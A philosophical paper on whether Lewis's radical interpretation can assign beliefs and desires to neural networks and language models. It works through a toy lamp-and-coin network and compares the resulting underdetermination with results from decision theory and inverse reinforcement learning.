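Elliott thinks a separate first stage is unnecessary, because Lewis defined all mental states jointly. The interpreter identifies even an experience partly by its effects. For example, if round things typically cause some state in Karl, but that state doesn't change his beliefs and behavior as seeing something round normally would, it is a worse candidate for that experience. The interpreter can also treat Karl's options as unknown and work them out along with his experiences, beliefs and desires.

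Simultaneous equations work the same way. Together, x + y = 10 and x − y = 2 imply that x is 6 and y is 4, though neither value is fixed before the other. But joint definition doesn't guarantee a single solution, and extra unknowns make several solutions more likely.

Elliott discusses an extreme case, Williams's "option-fatalist", who is always certain that she can do only one thing, and always does it. Her only option automatically has the highest expected value, so rationalization doesn't limit which desires we can attribute to her. Similarly, if the game network is certain at every chest that opening it is the only option, its behavior fits a value of −10 for gold as well as it fits a value of 10.

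This interpretation is more tempting for a network than for a person, because a network with no random step can produce only one output given its weights and input. An interpreter who counted as options only what was possible in that sense would interpret every such network as an option-fatalist.

Elliott replies that other constraints exclude the fatalist. Someone who started with reasonable beliefs and had a normal lifetime of evidence would not be certain that only one act was ever possible, and we can know this without knowing the details of the evidence. The reply works fairly well for the game network, because training usually involves trying different keys in similar situations, and a reasonable learner would conclude that more than one is available. It is weaker for a network that sorts photographs and never receives information about its own outputs, because the case against fatalism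 then depends entirely on which initial beliefs are reasonable.

Elliott points out that Williams can't give this reply, because Williams has to settle Sally's options before assigning her any beliefs. Elliott doubts that anyone can do that. Settling the options first is easier with a network. If the last layer of the game network has one unit per key, an interpreter can read a list of alternatives off the wiring diagram. But the diagram doesn't determine how to describe those alternatives, so the interpreter still needs Elliott's method of checking each description against everything else.

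### Pixels and keys, or chests and moves

Even if we exclude the hidden contents, the game network's evidence could be either that a brown rectangle is on the screen or that a chest is ahead. The two always appeared together during training.

*Consciousness Meets Lewisian Interpretation Theory* (Pautz 2021) describes a planet with the same structure. Every object there is either black with a smaller red object sealed inside it or white with a smaller green one inside. A fast natural process keeps the colors paired this way. When Karl looks at a black object, his brain state tracks both the black surface and the red thing inside. Pautz argues that the physical facts don't determine which of them the state represents, at least if representing is a matter of tracking. He considers this intolerable, because it can't be indeterminate whether Karl's experience is blackish or reddish. That reason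 doesn't apply to a network that has no experiences, so there may be no answer to whether such a network perceives rectangles or chests.

Tests can still rule out some descriptions. If researchers recolor the chests green and the network opens them as before, "brown rectangle" was the wrong description of its evidence. They could also paint a chest on the screen when there is none in the game. The network will try to open it, because its input is the same as for a real chest. It has misperceived if its evidence was that there is a chest ahead, but if its evidence was only the picture, it has perceived correctly and drawn a false conclusion. Its response to a single painted chest can't distinguish these two cases. But if the network has a memory and becomes warier after several painted chests, that favors the picture, since its credence that such pictures indicate real chests can fall as it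 encounters more fakes.

The outputs raise the same question, because the network's act could be pressing the right-hand key or moving the figure to the right. Lewis counted only raw behavior in 1974, which suggests that the act is pressing the key. Elliott cites later passages where Lewis asks for options that the agent can make true at will, described as specifically as its control allows. This also favors pressing the key, since a wall may stop the figure from moving.

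How the interpreter describes the network's actions affects which desires it assigns to the network. Suppose that on one level the game swaps the left and right keys without any sign on the screen. There is a pit on the left, and the network presses the right-hand key and falls in. If its action was moving left, it chose the pit, and the interpreter must explain why it wanted to fall in. If its action was pressing a key, it falsely believed that the key would take it away from the pit. The second description is better because it gives the network a belief that was reasonable given its training and an understandable desire to avoid the pit.

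Describing acts more cautiously doesn't always help. Schwarz (2020) argues in *Objects of Choice* that an agent's options should contain no information the agent is unsure of, but should be rich enough to distinguish all the available acts. These demands often conflict, and sometimes no description seems to meet both. If the game occasionally fails to register a key, the network can't be sure of pressing it. The interpreter could instead describe the option as "the third output unit is the most active", but the network may have no beliefs about its output units. Schwarz proposes adding a special class of "virtual" options to the model of a rational agent.

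### Tokens, replies and tool calls

A language model receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a user types "The bridge is closed", the evidence might be that those tokens arrived, that somebody wrote that the bridge is closed, or that the bridge is closed. The last cannot be right in general. On the usual rule for updating, a subject becomes certain of its evidence. A model that read one report saying that the bridge was closed and another saying that it was open would have to be certain of both, and no coherent credence function allows that. So the evidence should be about the text, and the model may then believe the report to some degree. (Whether its beliefs are about anything other than tokens is a further question.)

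More things could count as the network's acts. At each step the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a separate program usually uses these probabilities to draw one token at random. Suppose that after some question the network gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, gives "no" almost 0.3, and splits the tiny remainder among all the other tokens.

If the act is the token that the program draws, the assignment of beliefs and desires has to make sense of every token the program could have drawn, because it must fit what the network would do as well as what it does. Each of those tokens must have the highest expected value or tie for it. The standard way of computing the probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, so without a cutoff on unlikely tokens they all tie, and the model counts as indifferent between "yes", "no" and gibberish. The interpreter could dismiss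 the rare tokens as slips, since Lewis never required perfect rationality. But "yes" and "no" would still tie, and the assignment wouldn't explain why one is more than twice as likely as the other.

If the act is producing the whole distribution of probabilities, the result is very different. In its main phase of training, a language model gets a score equal to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Ignore the rare tokens, and suppose the model has credence 0.7 that the next one is "yes". It can then expect these scores:

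- Giving "yes" a probability of 0.7: 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 ≈ −0.61
- Giving "yes" a probability of 0.9: 0.7 × ln 0.9 + 0.3 × ln 0.1 ≈ −0.76

With this score, a forecaster always does best by reporting its actual credence, so the model looks like a forecaster that wants to predict text well and is 70 percent confident of "yes". Later training often rewards something other than prediction, so other values may fit a finished model better. Still, redescribing the act has changed the interpretation from indifference to a definite credence and aim.

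Schwarz's first demand favors the distribution over the token, since the network can't be sure which token the program will draw. This uncertainty would matter less if we counted the program as part of the subject.

People who use language models usually treat the whole reply as the act. A reply can inform or mislead someone, which a single "the" can't do. But a 300-token reply takes 300 runs of the network, each of which receives the text so far. It is reasonable to call the reply one act if some inner state early on already guides how it will end. Otherwise it is more like a series of acts, none of which is a choice of the whole reply.

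Some of a model's replies are tool calls, which are text in a set format that other software carries out, for example by deleting a file. The model can produce the same text in a test environment, where it may delete nothing, so whether a file disappears depends on what the output is connected to. It is therefore safer to treat the command as the model's act and the deletion as a consequence that the model may or may not expect.

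### Whether the starting contents require consciousness

Pautz accepts that something has to come before belief, but thinks functions can't supply all of it. When Sally sees the tomato, it consciously appears to her that something red and round is there. Pautz argues that this content is inseparable from what the experience is like, which depends only on what happens inside her. He concludes that the content can't come from a function that involves the outside world. He thinks the appearance by itself gives Sally a reason to believe that something round is there, which would explain why it is so hard not to believe it. He keeps the order of Williams's stages but puts conscious experience into the first.

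Pautz discusses Blockhead, an imaginary unconscious robot that looks human and takes every response from a giant table. On Pautz's view, Blockhead has no beliefs, because belief requires the right connections to conscious experience. An unconscious network would fail the same requirement, however sophisticated its processing. It would have no evidence in the relevant sense, so no belief–desire assignment would be correct.

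Another of Pautz's examples suggests why a network's ability to detect things would not persuade him. Sally has an unconscious mechanism that responds only to exactly 1,920,762,973 grains of sand, by making her scratch her head. Pautz denies that she believes there are that many grains, because to her it just looks like a lot of sand. Every detector in an unconscious network would be like that mechanism.

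Williams denies that experience provides reasons on its own. He holds that reasons for belief arise only within a system that has the purpose of producing true beliefs, and the randomly formed copy of Sally has no purposes. He admits that it is hard not to think the copy perceives something. But it is similarly hard not to think that its reddish experience is supposed to have a red cause, which would give the experience a function, and he regards both temptations as the same error. He also calls a creature "as dumb as a toaster" if it has all of Sally's conscious experiences but its behavior comes from a look-up table.

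If Williams is right about these cases, consciousness is not enough for belief. But the cases don't show that belief is possible without consciousness, because in both of them consciousness is present and the functions or the processing are missing. An unconscious network would have the functions and the processing but no consciousness, so there Williams has to rely on his general theory, which identifies perceptions by their function, whether or not they are conscious. He concedes that he has no theory of what makes experiences feel as they do, and agrees with Pautz that he can't put off the question forever.

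Lewis's procedure has no separate test for consciousness, because he identifies experiences, like beliefs, by their causal roles. Someone who agrees with Pautz could still apply the procedure to an unconscious network, but would have to treat the results as attitudes in Chalmers's broader sense, in which a thermostat also has attitudes.

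## Fit with behavior, worked through on a small network

Once an interpreter has decided what counts as a network's evidence and acts, they can use arithmetic to check whether an assignment of beliefs and desires fits the network's behavior. For a very small network, anyone can do all of it by hand. Very different assignments can fit the same behavior, and theorems from decision theory and machine learning show that this isn't specific to the example.

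### Lewis's formula for fit

Lewis gave the formula in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*. He took an assignment (C, U) to cover all possible worlds, where a world is a complete way things could be. C gives each world a probability, representing how likely the subject finds it before having any evidence. U gives each world a score for how much the subject wants it. (Lewis wrote V for this function.)

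When evidence e arrives, the subject's credence in the worlds where e is false drops to zero, and its credence in the others rises in proportion until the total is 1 again. Statisticians call this step conditionalizing on e. The expected value of an option b is then the average value of the remaining worlds in which the subject takes b, weighted by credence:

EV(b | e) = Σ C(w | e and b) × U(w), summed over all worlds w

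A pair (C, U) rationalizes doing b after e if no alternative has a higher expected value. The pair fits the subject if the subject would do something the pair rationalizes, whatever the evidence. The same pair has to work for all possible evidence, so the interpreter can't give Karl new basic desires every time he does something surprising.

Lewis called his simplifications "dire", since the formula leaves out intentions, changes in basic values and limits on the subject's logical ability. These omissions hardly matter for the network below, which has no memory and makes only one kind of choice. Elliott points out that the formula follows an evidential version of decision theory, which treats an act as evidence about the world, although Lewis preferred a version based on what acts cause. The two versions agree in this example because pressing the button neither moves the coin nor gives any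 information about it.

### Four assignments for one network

The network has one input, x, which is 1 when a lamp is lit and 0 when it is not. A single hidden unit computes h = 2x − 1, and the output is 4h. (These units pass on negative totals unchanged.) A machine presses a button if the output is positive. So the network's complete behavior is:

- Lamp lit: x = 1, h = 1, output 4, press
- Lamp unlit: x = 0, h = −1, output −4, don't press

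Pressing costs 1, and a coin worth 2 may lie under the button. The network has no input that would carry information about the coin, either before or after it presses. Here are four assignments, with not pressing always worth 0:

| Assignment | Credence in a coin (lit, unlit) | What it values | Pressing when lit | Pressing when unlit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money-seeking | 0.9, 0.1 | Coin +2, cost −1 | 0.9 × 2 − 1 = +0.8 | 0.1 × 2 − 1 = −0.8 |
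| Money-losing | 0.1, 0.9 | Coin −2, cost +1 | 0.1 × (−2) + 1 = +0.8 | 0.9 × (−2) + 1 = −0.8 |
| High-stakes | 0.6, 0.4 | Coin +8, cost −4 | 0.6 × 8 − 4 = +0.8 | 0.4 × 8 − 4 = −0.8 |
| Coin-indifferent | Any | Pressing when lit +0.8, when unlit −0.8 | +0.8 | −0.8 |

All four assignments fit the network's behavior perfectly. On the money-seeking assignment, the network wants money and takes the lamp as a good sign of a coin. On the money-losing one, it wants to be poorer and takes the lamp as a sign that there is no coin. On the high-stakes one, it thinks the lamp is only slightly informative. Multiplying all the values by four would not be a real difference on its own, but the credences have changed too. On the coin-indifferent assignment, the network doesn't care about coins and likes pressing a button when a lamp is on.

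Fit does exclude a network that wants money but has the money-losing credences, because such a network would press when the lamp was unlit. It also excludes one that cares only about money and thinks the lamp has nothing to do with coins. That network would press in both cases or in neither, unless its credence was exactly 0.5.

If Karl were human, we could lift the button, show him the coin and see whether he looked pleased. We can't do this with the network, because it has no input for coins. Adding a camera would give us a different network, whose behavior would depend on the weights we gave the camera's signal. So the two lines of behavior above are all of the network's evidence-counterfactual dispositions, and all four assignments fit them.

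The equal expected values of 0.8 and −0.8 are more than fit requires. Pressing only needs an expected value of at least zero when the lamp is lit and at most zero when it isn't. For a network that wants coins, let v be the value of a coin, k the cost of pressing, and p the credence in a coin. Then the assignment fits whenever

p(unlit) ≤ k/v ≤ p(lit)

With a cost of 1 and a coin worth 2, any credence of at least 0.5 when lit and at most 0.5 when unlit would fit the behavior. But the four assignments would still be tied even if an interpreter could measure how strongly the network favored pressing.

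Lewis explained in general terms why such ties arise. Fit depends only on two things: the total credence in each class of worlds that are alike in the subject's evidence and behavior, and the average value of the worlds in that class. The worlds where the lamp is lit and the network presses form one such class, and on all four assignments their average value is 0.8. The interpreter can shift credence and value between the worlds with a coin and the worlds without one, provided that the average doesn't change. (Lewis used this fact to argue for further principles against contrived contents.)

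Fit also doesn't determine the network's prior credence that the lamp is lit. The network acts only after receiving its input, so a prior of 0.01 fits its behavior as well as 0.99.

### Adding a price

Perhaps the trouble is that the network makes so few choices. Suppose we add a second input, k, a price shown on a display, and change the output to 1.6x + 0.2 − k. The network now presses at any price below 1.8 when the lamp is lit, and below 0.2 when it isn't.

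The money-seeking assignment still fits, since 0.9 × 2 is 1.8 and 0.1 × 2 is 0.2. The additional choices rule out a rival, the high-stakes assignment. With a credence of 0.6 and a coin worth two units of money, the network should stop pressing at a price of 1.2 when the lamp is lit, but it keeps pressing up to 1.8.

The network's behavior doesn't completely fix its credences. If the network values a coin at four units of money, credences of 0.45 and 0.05 also lead it to stop pressing at 1.8 and 0.2. We can infer from its behavior that it considers a coin nine times as likely when the lamp is lit as when it isn't, but not how likely it considers a coin in either case.

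We can make the money-losing assignment fit the network's behavior by adding one more false belief. A network that wants to lose money should prefer high prices, so suppose it also believes that the display is backwards and that the real price is 2 − k. When the lamp is lit, it expects to pay 2 − k and to gain only 0.1 × 2 from a coin, for a net loss of 1.8 − k. When the lamp is unlit, it expects a net loss of 2 − k − 1.8, which is 0.2 − k. Since it wants losses, it will press in exactly the cases where the real network does.

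The coin-indifferent assignment is even easier to construct. Under it, the network values pressing at 1.8 minus the displayed number when the lamp is lit, and at 0.2 minus that number when it isn't. An interpreter can construct such an assignment for any network by treating the act itself, in the circumstances where the network performs it, as what the network wants.

The price eliminated the most ordinary of the three rival assignments. The two strange ones survived because they can accommodate new behavior by adding a strange belief or desire. If we find them absurd, our reason must be something other than the behavior.

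### What a full set of preferences would fix

Decision theorists have studied a version of the problem with more data, in which we know a subject's preferences among a great many things, including gambles and possible states of affairs it will never get to choose. They ask what credences and values we can infer from those preferences. A representation theorem gives conditions, called axioms, under which some pair of credences and values yields exactly those preferences. Frank Ramsey proved the first such theorem, and the statistician Leonard Savage published another in 1954. Elliott notes that in both cases the preferences fix the credences uniquely and the values up to the choice of a unit and a zero.

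The theorem closest to Lewis's formula concerns the decision theory of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, and rests on mathematics by Ethan Bolker. Jeffrey's subject ranks propositions by how welcome it would find the news that they were true. The desirability of a proposition X, written V(X), is the average of U over the worlds where X is true, weighted by C. Even a complete ranking of this sort, satisfying every one of the axioms, leaves some freedom. If (C, V) yields the ranking, so does any pair of the form

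C'(X) = C(X) × (cV(X) + d)

V'(X) = (aV(X) + b) / (cV(X) + d)

where a, b, c and d are constants. There are three restrictions. cV(X) + d must be positive for every X that the subject considers possible, since otherwise some credences would be zero or negative. It must equal 1 when X is a tautology (a proposition that is bound to be true), so that credences still add up to 1. And ad − bc must be positive, which keeps the ranking in the same order.

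Suppose Karl is waiting for news of a harvest, and an interpreter assigns him the credences and desirabilities in the middle column below. The average desirability is 0, so d must be 1. With a = 1 and b = 0, setting c to 0.5 gives the left column, and setting it to −0.5 gives the right column.

| News | Optimistic Karl | Even-handed Karl | Pessimistic Karl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good harvest | credence 0.6, value 0.67 | credence 0.4, value 1 | credence 0.2, value 2 |
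| Ordinary harvest | credence 0.2, value 0 | credence 0.2, value 0 | credence 0.2, value 0 |
| Bad harvest | credence 0.2, value −2 | credence 0.4, value −1 | credence 0.6, value −0.67 |

The three versions of Karl rank all news about the harvest the same way. For example, they all place "the harvest wasn't bad" between "it was good" and "it was ordinary", though they give it different desirabilities (0.5, 0.67 and 1). One version thinks a good harvest is three times as likely as a bad one, and another thinks the reverse. But in all three, credence times value is about 0.4 for a good harvest, 0 for an ordinary one and −0.4 for a bad one. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out in *Radical interpretation and decision theory* that preferences in Jeffrey's theory determine only these products, not the credences and values separately.

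The freedom disappears when c has to be zero. In the example, c can be anything between −1 and 1, because desirability runs from −1 to 1 and cV + 1 must stay positive. The wider the range of desirability, the closer to zero c has to be. If desirability has no upper or lower limit, any value of c except zero would make some credence negative. Then C' is the same as C, and only the unit and zero of desirability are left to choose. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson write that it is enough if there is always something the subject would prefer, but the formula also requires that desirability have no floor, because with a floor and no ceiling c can still be a small positive number.

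Unlimited desires seem psychologically doubtful in people, and some philosophers consider them irrational. A network's behavior gives no reason to assume them either, because a network with finitely many possible inputs and outputs makes only finitely many choices, and whenever an assignment with unlimited values fits those choices, one with limited values does too.

### The trilemma and Elliott's reply

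Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that an interpreter who relies on representation theorems faces a trilemma. With any existing theorem, either the subject's preferences don't settle what it believes, or the axioms are too demanding for any real subject, or the interpreter needs preferences that the physical facts don't supply.

Jeffrey's theorem has the problem of Karl and the harvest. Savage avoids it with a stronger assumption, that the subject has preferences among all possible ways of matching consequences to states of the world. These include constant acts, which have the same consequence whatever the world is like. In the lamp example, a constant act would deliver a coin from under the button whether or not a coin was there. A later version by Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu needs only two constant acts, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson consider even that too many. If Karl thinks a meteorite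 might wipe out humanity, some act in his ranking would need to have the same consequence whether that happens or humanity lasts another 200,000 years. It's hard to see how any act could do that, or how Karl could believe that it did.

James Joyce extends Jeffrey's theory with facts about which propositions the subject finds more likely. These facts remove the ambiguity, but they are already about beliefs, so an interpreter can't start with them. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditionals, such as "if it's chicken for dinner, there will be white wine" and "if it's beef, there will be beer". We can let Karl choose between chicken with wine and beef with beer, but no choice of dinner would reveal which of the two conditionals he would rather learn. Asking a language model to pick one of the two sentences wouldn't solve the problem, because on Lewis's order of work the interpreter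 doesn't yet know what the model means by "if".

Elliott replies that Lewis never relied on representation theorems. He accepts that they influenced Lewis, who mentioned them in a 1993 letter as a source he shared with Davidson. But Lewis's formula requires only that at least one pair (C, U) make sense of the subject's behavior. The theorems' axioms are stronger than that because they are meant to guarantee a representation and, in some cases, a unique one. Jeffrey pointed out that his theorem assumes more than his theory does. Nobody would recognize these extra axioms as part of common sense, so Lewis had no reason to require them.

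Elliott also argues that Karl's choice between two options can differ from his preference between them, because learning that his other options are unavailable can change his beliefs. Economists often assume that Karl prefers whichever option he would choose if those two were his only options. But suppose Karl is riding a bicycle toward another cyclist who is in the wrong lane. He would most like to change lanes, and he would rather continue and let the other rider move than stop. If he finds that he can't change lanes, he might infer that the other cyclist can't either, and then he would stop. For this reason, Lewis's formula uses what subjects would do after different evidence, not what they would do with different options.

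The example works less well for some networks. A game-playing network might have an output unit for each key, with a separate program that presses the key with the highest output. We can change the program to press the key with the second-highest output instead. The network receives no sign of the change, so the change can't affect what the network believes. This gives us a ranking of the keys on the same evidence, which nobody could get from Karl. But the ranking may not reflect the network's preferences, since training may have shaped only the choice of the top key.

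Elliott is right that Lewis never needed the theorems, so it is no objection to Lewis that their axioms are unrealistic or their inputs unavailable. But this reply doesn't remove the underdetermination. Elliott himself thinks the real lesson of the theorems is that preferences usually fail to fix credences and values except under unrealistic conditions. Lewis therefore has to rely on his constraints on how a subject should respond to evidence and on what it is reasonable to believe and want. Those constraints are hard to apply to the lamp-and-coin network, because it never receives any evidence about coins.

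### Inferring rewards from a known world

Machine-learning researchers face the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where they try to infer a person's or program's goals from its behavior. They describe the subject's goals with a reward function, which scores each step, and its surroundings with a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. A planner is any procedure that turns the rewards into a policy. The reward function corresponds roughly to U, and the subject's own model of the transitions corresponds to part of C. The results differ in which of these the researchers take as known.

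In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) assume that we know the transition probabilities and how the subject plans. They then determine exactly which reward functions lead to the same behavior, so that we couldn't distinguish them even with unlimited data.

One source of ambiguity is S'-redistribution, which means moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose we know that the network's credence in a coin is 0.9 when the lamp is lit and 0.1 when it is unlit, as on the money-seeking assignment, where pressing is worth 1 with a coin and −1 without one. When the lamp is lit, the network could instead value pressing at 0 with a coin and 8 without one, since 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 8 is also 0.8. When the lamp is unlit, it could value pressing at −8 with a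 coin and 0 without one. With these values, the network would always prefer that there be no coin when it presses. So knowing all of its beliefs wouldn't tell us whether it likes coins.

These alternative values depend on the lamp. If we require a coin to have the same value whether or not the lamp is lit, and take the expected values of 0.8 and −0.8 as given, two equations are left:

- 0.9 × (value with coin) + 0.1 × (value without) = 0.8
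- 0.1 × (value with coin) + 0.9 × (value without) = −0.8

The only solution is 1 with a coin and −1 without, which is the money-seeking assignment. The requirement that rules out the other assignments restricts what sort of thing the network may care about, and nothing in the network's behavior imposes it.

Another source of ambiguity is potential shaping, which adds a bonus for entering a state and an offsetting penalty for leaving it. Suppose a player's future points count for a tenth less with each step. A bonus of 4.5 points for entering a room and a penalty of 5 for leaving it on the next step then cancel out exactly. The player has no reason to act differently, although a list of its rewards would now include a liking for that room.

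How much ambiguity is left depends on how the subject chooses. Skalse and colleagues show that if it chooses noisily, picking better options more often according to a specific formula, its policy fixes the rewards up to redistribution and potential shaping. We can then infer from the frequencies how much better one option is than another. If the subject always takes the best option, as the lamp network does, we can infer only which option is best, so more reward functions remain. But even noisy choices wouldn't distinguish the four assignments, because all four give the same expected values as well as the same choices.

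This ambiguity is harmless if we only want to copy the subject's behavior in the same surroundings, but it can matter a great deal elsewhere. Skalse and colleagues prove that rewards equivalent in one environment can have almost any average value in another, wherever the transition probabilities differ. Suppose the chance of a coin under a lit lamp drops from 0.9 to 0.4, and the subject knows it. On the money-seeking values, pressing is worth 0.4 − 0.6, or −0.2, so the subject should stop. On the alternative values of 0 with a coin and 8 without, pressing is worth 0.6 × 8, or 4.8, so the subject should press more readily.

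Lewis's formula can use this difference because it covers what the subject would do after any possible evidence, including evidence that the odds have changed. In effect, his interpreter observes the subject in many environments, which is one of the remedies that Skalse and colleagues suggest. The remedy works only for a network that can take in such evidence, and the lamp-and-coin network can't.

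### Inferring a world model from known goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that if we know what a subject wants, we can often infer what it believes. Their agent is a policy that takes a goal and the history so far and selects an action. A goal is a series of subgoals to reach in order, or a choice between several such series. They assume that the agent can observe its whole environment and that its success rate at these goals is not too far below the best possible. They don't assume that it is rational in any other sense, or that it contains anything that looks like a model.

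Suppose an agent has a lever that sometimes opens a door. We give it a goal it can achieve by pulling the lever 50 times and having the door open either more than 30 times or at most 30 times. Its first move must show which of these two outcomes it is attempting. If a competent agent attempts the first, the door probably opens more than about 60 percent of the time. We can then repeat the test with other cutoffs and estimate the probability from the cutoff at which the agent switches.

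For an agent that can achieve goals with up to n subgoals, and whose success rate falls short of the best possible by a fraction of at most δ, the error in the estimate of a probability P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a perfect agent with n = 51 and a true probability of 0.5, this comes to 0.1. An agent that succeeds half as often as a perfect agent gives the same accuracy if n is 101. Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

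The result is very different for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover even partial information about the transition probabilities from the policy of an agent that is optimal only for one-step goals. The lamp-and-coin network also acts in a single step, but we can learn slightly more about it because we know that not pressing is worth 0. If we knew that it wanted money, we could conclude only that its credence in a coin was at least 0.5 when the lamp was lit and at most 0.5 when it wasn't.

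Even the positive result gives Lewis less than it might seem to. It recovers the actual probabilities in the environment, which the policy must reflect if the agent is to succeed. Lewis wants the subject's beliefs, which may be false. Richens and colleagues show that the same method recovers the agent's own model if we assume instead that it acts consistently with that model, but then we have assumed that there is one. They also make no claim that the agent uses the model or, in any deeper sense, knows what it contains. (Their proof doesn't cover hidden facts like the coin, either, though *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) takes up that kind of case.)

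The method also needs the goals in advance. If a network follows written instructions, an interpreter could take the goals from those, but would then be assuming that the network wants to do what the instructions describe, which is part of what Lewis was trying to derive.

### When rationality is unknown too

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that we know how the subject plans. They give the interpreter complete knowledge of the policy and the environment, and ask which pairs of a planner and a reward function could have produced that policy. Their first theorem is that any reward function can be part of such a pair, because for any policy there is a planner that ignores the rewards and always produces that policy.

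Three of the pairs that they describe make the problem vivid. For the lamp-and-coin network, they would be:

- The network wants nothing at all, and its planner presses when the lamp is lit regardless.
- The network wants to press when the lamp is lit and not to press when it isn't, and its planner picks the best option.
- The network wants the opposite, and its planner always picks the worst option.

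Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler pairs doesn't rule these three out. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair that produces the policy can't be much simpler than the policy itself, because the policy can be worked out from the pair in one easy step. Each of the three pairs takes only a few more instructions to construct from the policy, so none is much more complex than the simplest pair that produces it. Similarly, reversing both the rewards and the planner's use of them in a sensible account of what people want and how they reason makes the description only slightly longer. They also argue, without proving it, that sensible accounts of people are much more complex than the three pairs, because they have to include the exact size and pattern of every human bias.

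They conclude that no amount of observation can supply the "normative assumptions" we need about what counts as a reasonable planner or reward function. They infer that people must already share such assumptions, since people often agree about what others want.

Lewis would have agreed, and his rationalization constraint is one such assumption. The table compares his resulting position with the machine-learning results.

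| What we know besides the behavior | What we don't know | What can be recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The environment and the planner | Rewards | Rewards up to certain transformations (Skalse and colleagues) |
| Goals, and that the agent is competent | World model | Nearly all of it for many-step goals, nothing for one-step goals (Richens and colleagues) |
| The environment | Rewards and planner | Nothing about the rewards (Armstrong and Mindermann) |
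| That the subject maximizes expected value | Credences and values | Class averages only (Lewis's formula) |

An interpreter who assumes that the network is rational can no longer vary the planner. They can't say that the network wants to lose money, correctly believes that a lit lamp means a coin, and always picks the option it likes least. On Lewis's causal definition, a state that regularly made its owner avoid something wouldn't be a desire for that thing, so the assumption isn't an arbitrary preference for flattering interpretations.

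But the subject's beliefs can reintroduce much of what this excludes. Armstrong and Mindermann count false beliefs as part of the planner, whereas Lewis counts them as part of C, which he leaves open. The money-losing assignment uses this freedom to reverse the network's credences while keeping the same perverse desire and sound reasoning.

Some desires are beyond rescue by any belief about the coin. Suppose we say that the network would rather press than not press whether or not there is a coin. Then no credence in a coin explains why it doesn't press when the lamp is unlit, and Lewis's formula rules the assignment out. With an unrestricted planner, we could have kept it and blamed the network's reasoning. (Lewis required only near-enough rationality, so an occasional lapse of this kind would be acceptable, but the network does this every time.)

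Of the three odd pairs, only the one with the planner that picks the worst option conflicts outright with Lewis's formula. The desire to press when the lamp is lit and not otherwise is paired with perfectly rational planning, and it is close to the coin-indifferent assignment. The pair in which the network wants nothing is also compatible with the formula, in a slightly different form. If U gives every world the same score, all options tie, and since Lewis allowed ties, total indifference fits anything the network might do.

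## What the weights and activations add

Four assignments fit everything the lamp-and-coin network would do, but Lewis's interpreter also knows what happens between the network's input and output. In his later work, Lewis interpreted inner states by their causes and effects, so if one assignment matched the network's inner workings better than the others, that would be a reason to prefer it.

### Maps, sentences and whole systems

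Lewis took beliefs and desires to be inner causes of behavior, but he didn't assume that each belief is a separate part of the brain. In *Reduction of Mind*, he compared a page of sentences with a map, both of which record that Collingwood is east of Fitzroy (both are suburbs of Melbourne). A scrap torn from the page could record only this fact, but any scrap of the map that shows it will also show more, such as roughly how big the suburbs are.

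Lewis thought common sense leaves open whether a mind is more like a map or a page of sentences. If it is like a map, he wrote, "beliefs" is a bogus plural, and "you have beliefs the way you have the blues". He considered neural networks even less like a page of sentences than a map is, and compared them to holograms. If you break up a hologram of a city map, each piece still shows the arrangement of all the suburbs, but more blurred.

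For this reason, Lewis gave content first to the whole system of beliefs and desires, and left open whether it divides into parts with contents of their own. Elliott quotes a 1986 letter in which Lewis wrote that the system must split up somehow, but that common-sense psychology is not a good guide to how. So the pair (C, U) describes the network's whole state, not any one unit.

Inner facts can still decide between some interpretations that fit the network's behavior equally well. Elliott's full statement of fit requires each state to cause behavior that its assigned attitudes make reasonable. It also requires that if evidence e takes a network from one state to another, the second state is assigned the first state's credences, conditionalized on e, and the same basic values. Suppose a lamp flashes either once or twice, and a network with memory behaves the same from then on in both cases.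 It may have forgotten the number of flashes, or it may remember and not care. If both histories lead to exactly the same activations, it has forgotten, because the same state can't be assigned both certainty that there was one flash and certainty that there were two.

### The hidden unit under four assignments

The lamp-and-coin network has no memory, so its only inner state is the value of its hidden unit, h, which is 1 when the lamp is lit and −1 when it isn't.

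On the money-seeking assignment, h = 1 is the state of expecting a coin. On the money-losing assignment, it is the state of expecting no coin. On the high-stakes assignment, it is the state of thinking a coin slightly more likely than not, and on the coin-indifferent assignment, it represents only that the lamp is lit. The state has the same causal role on all four assignments: the lamp causes it, and it causes the pressing.

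Intervening on the unit doesn't distinguish the two assignments, because both predict the same result. If an experimenter forced h to 1 while the lamp was unlit, the machine would press. On the money-seeking assignment, the intervention makes the network expect a coin, and on the money-losing one, it makes the network expect an empty button, which is what it wants.

Chalmers says that most theories of mental content rely on two principles, information and use. The information principle is that a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions. If lit lamps usually have coins under their buttons, this counts against reading h = 1 as "no coin". But that correlation depends on the network's surroundings, and the same weights would support the opposite reading in a building where lit lamps marked the empty buttons. The use principle is that a state's content depends on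 the processing and behavior it leads to. Chalmers notes that this often leaves the content indeterminate. It does so here, because pressing makes sense on any of these readings if we choose a matching desire.

### A second output

Suppose we add a second output, also equal to 4h, and the machine accepts a bet whenever it is positive. The bet wins one unit of money if there is a coin under the button and loses one unit if there isn't. The network now presses and bets when the lamp is lit, and does neither when it isn't. Three of the assignments already explain this:

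| Assignment | Value of betting when lit | Value of betting when unlit |
|---|---|---|
| Money-seeking | 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8 | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 |
| Money-losing | −(0.1 − 0.9) = +0.8 | −(0.9 − 0.1) = −0.8 |
| High-stakes | 4 × (0.6 − 0.4) = +0.8 | 4 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.8 |

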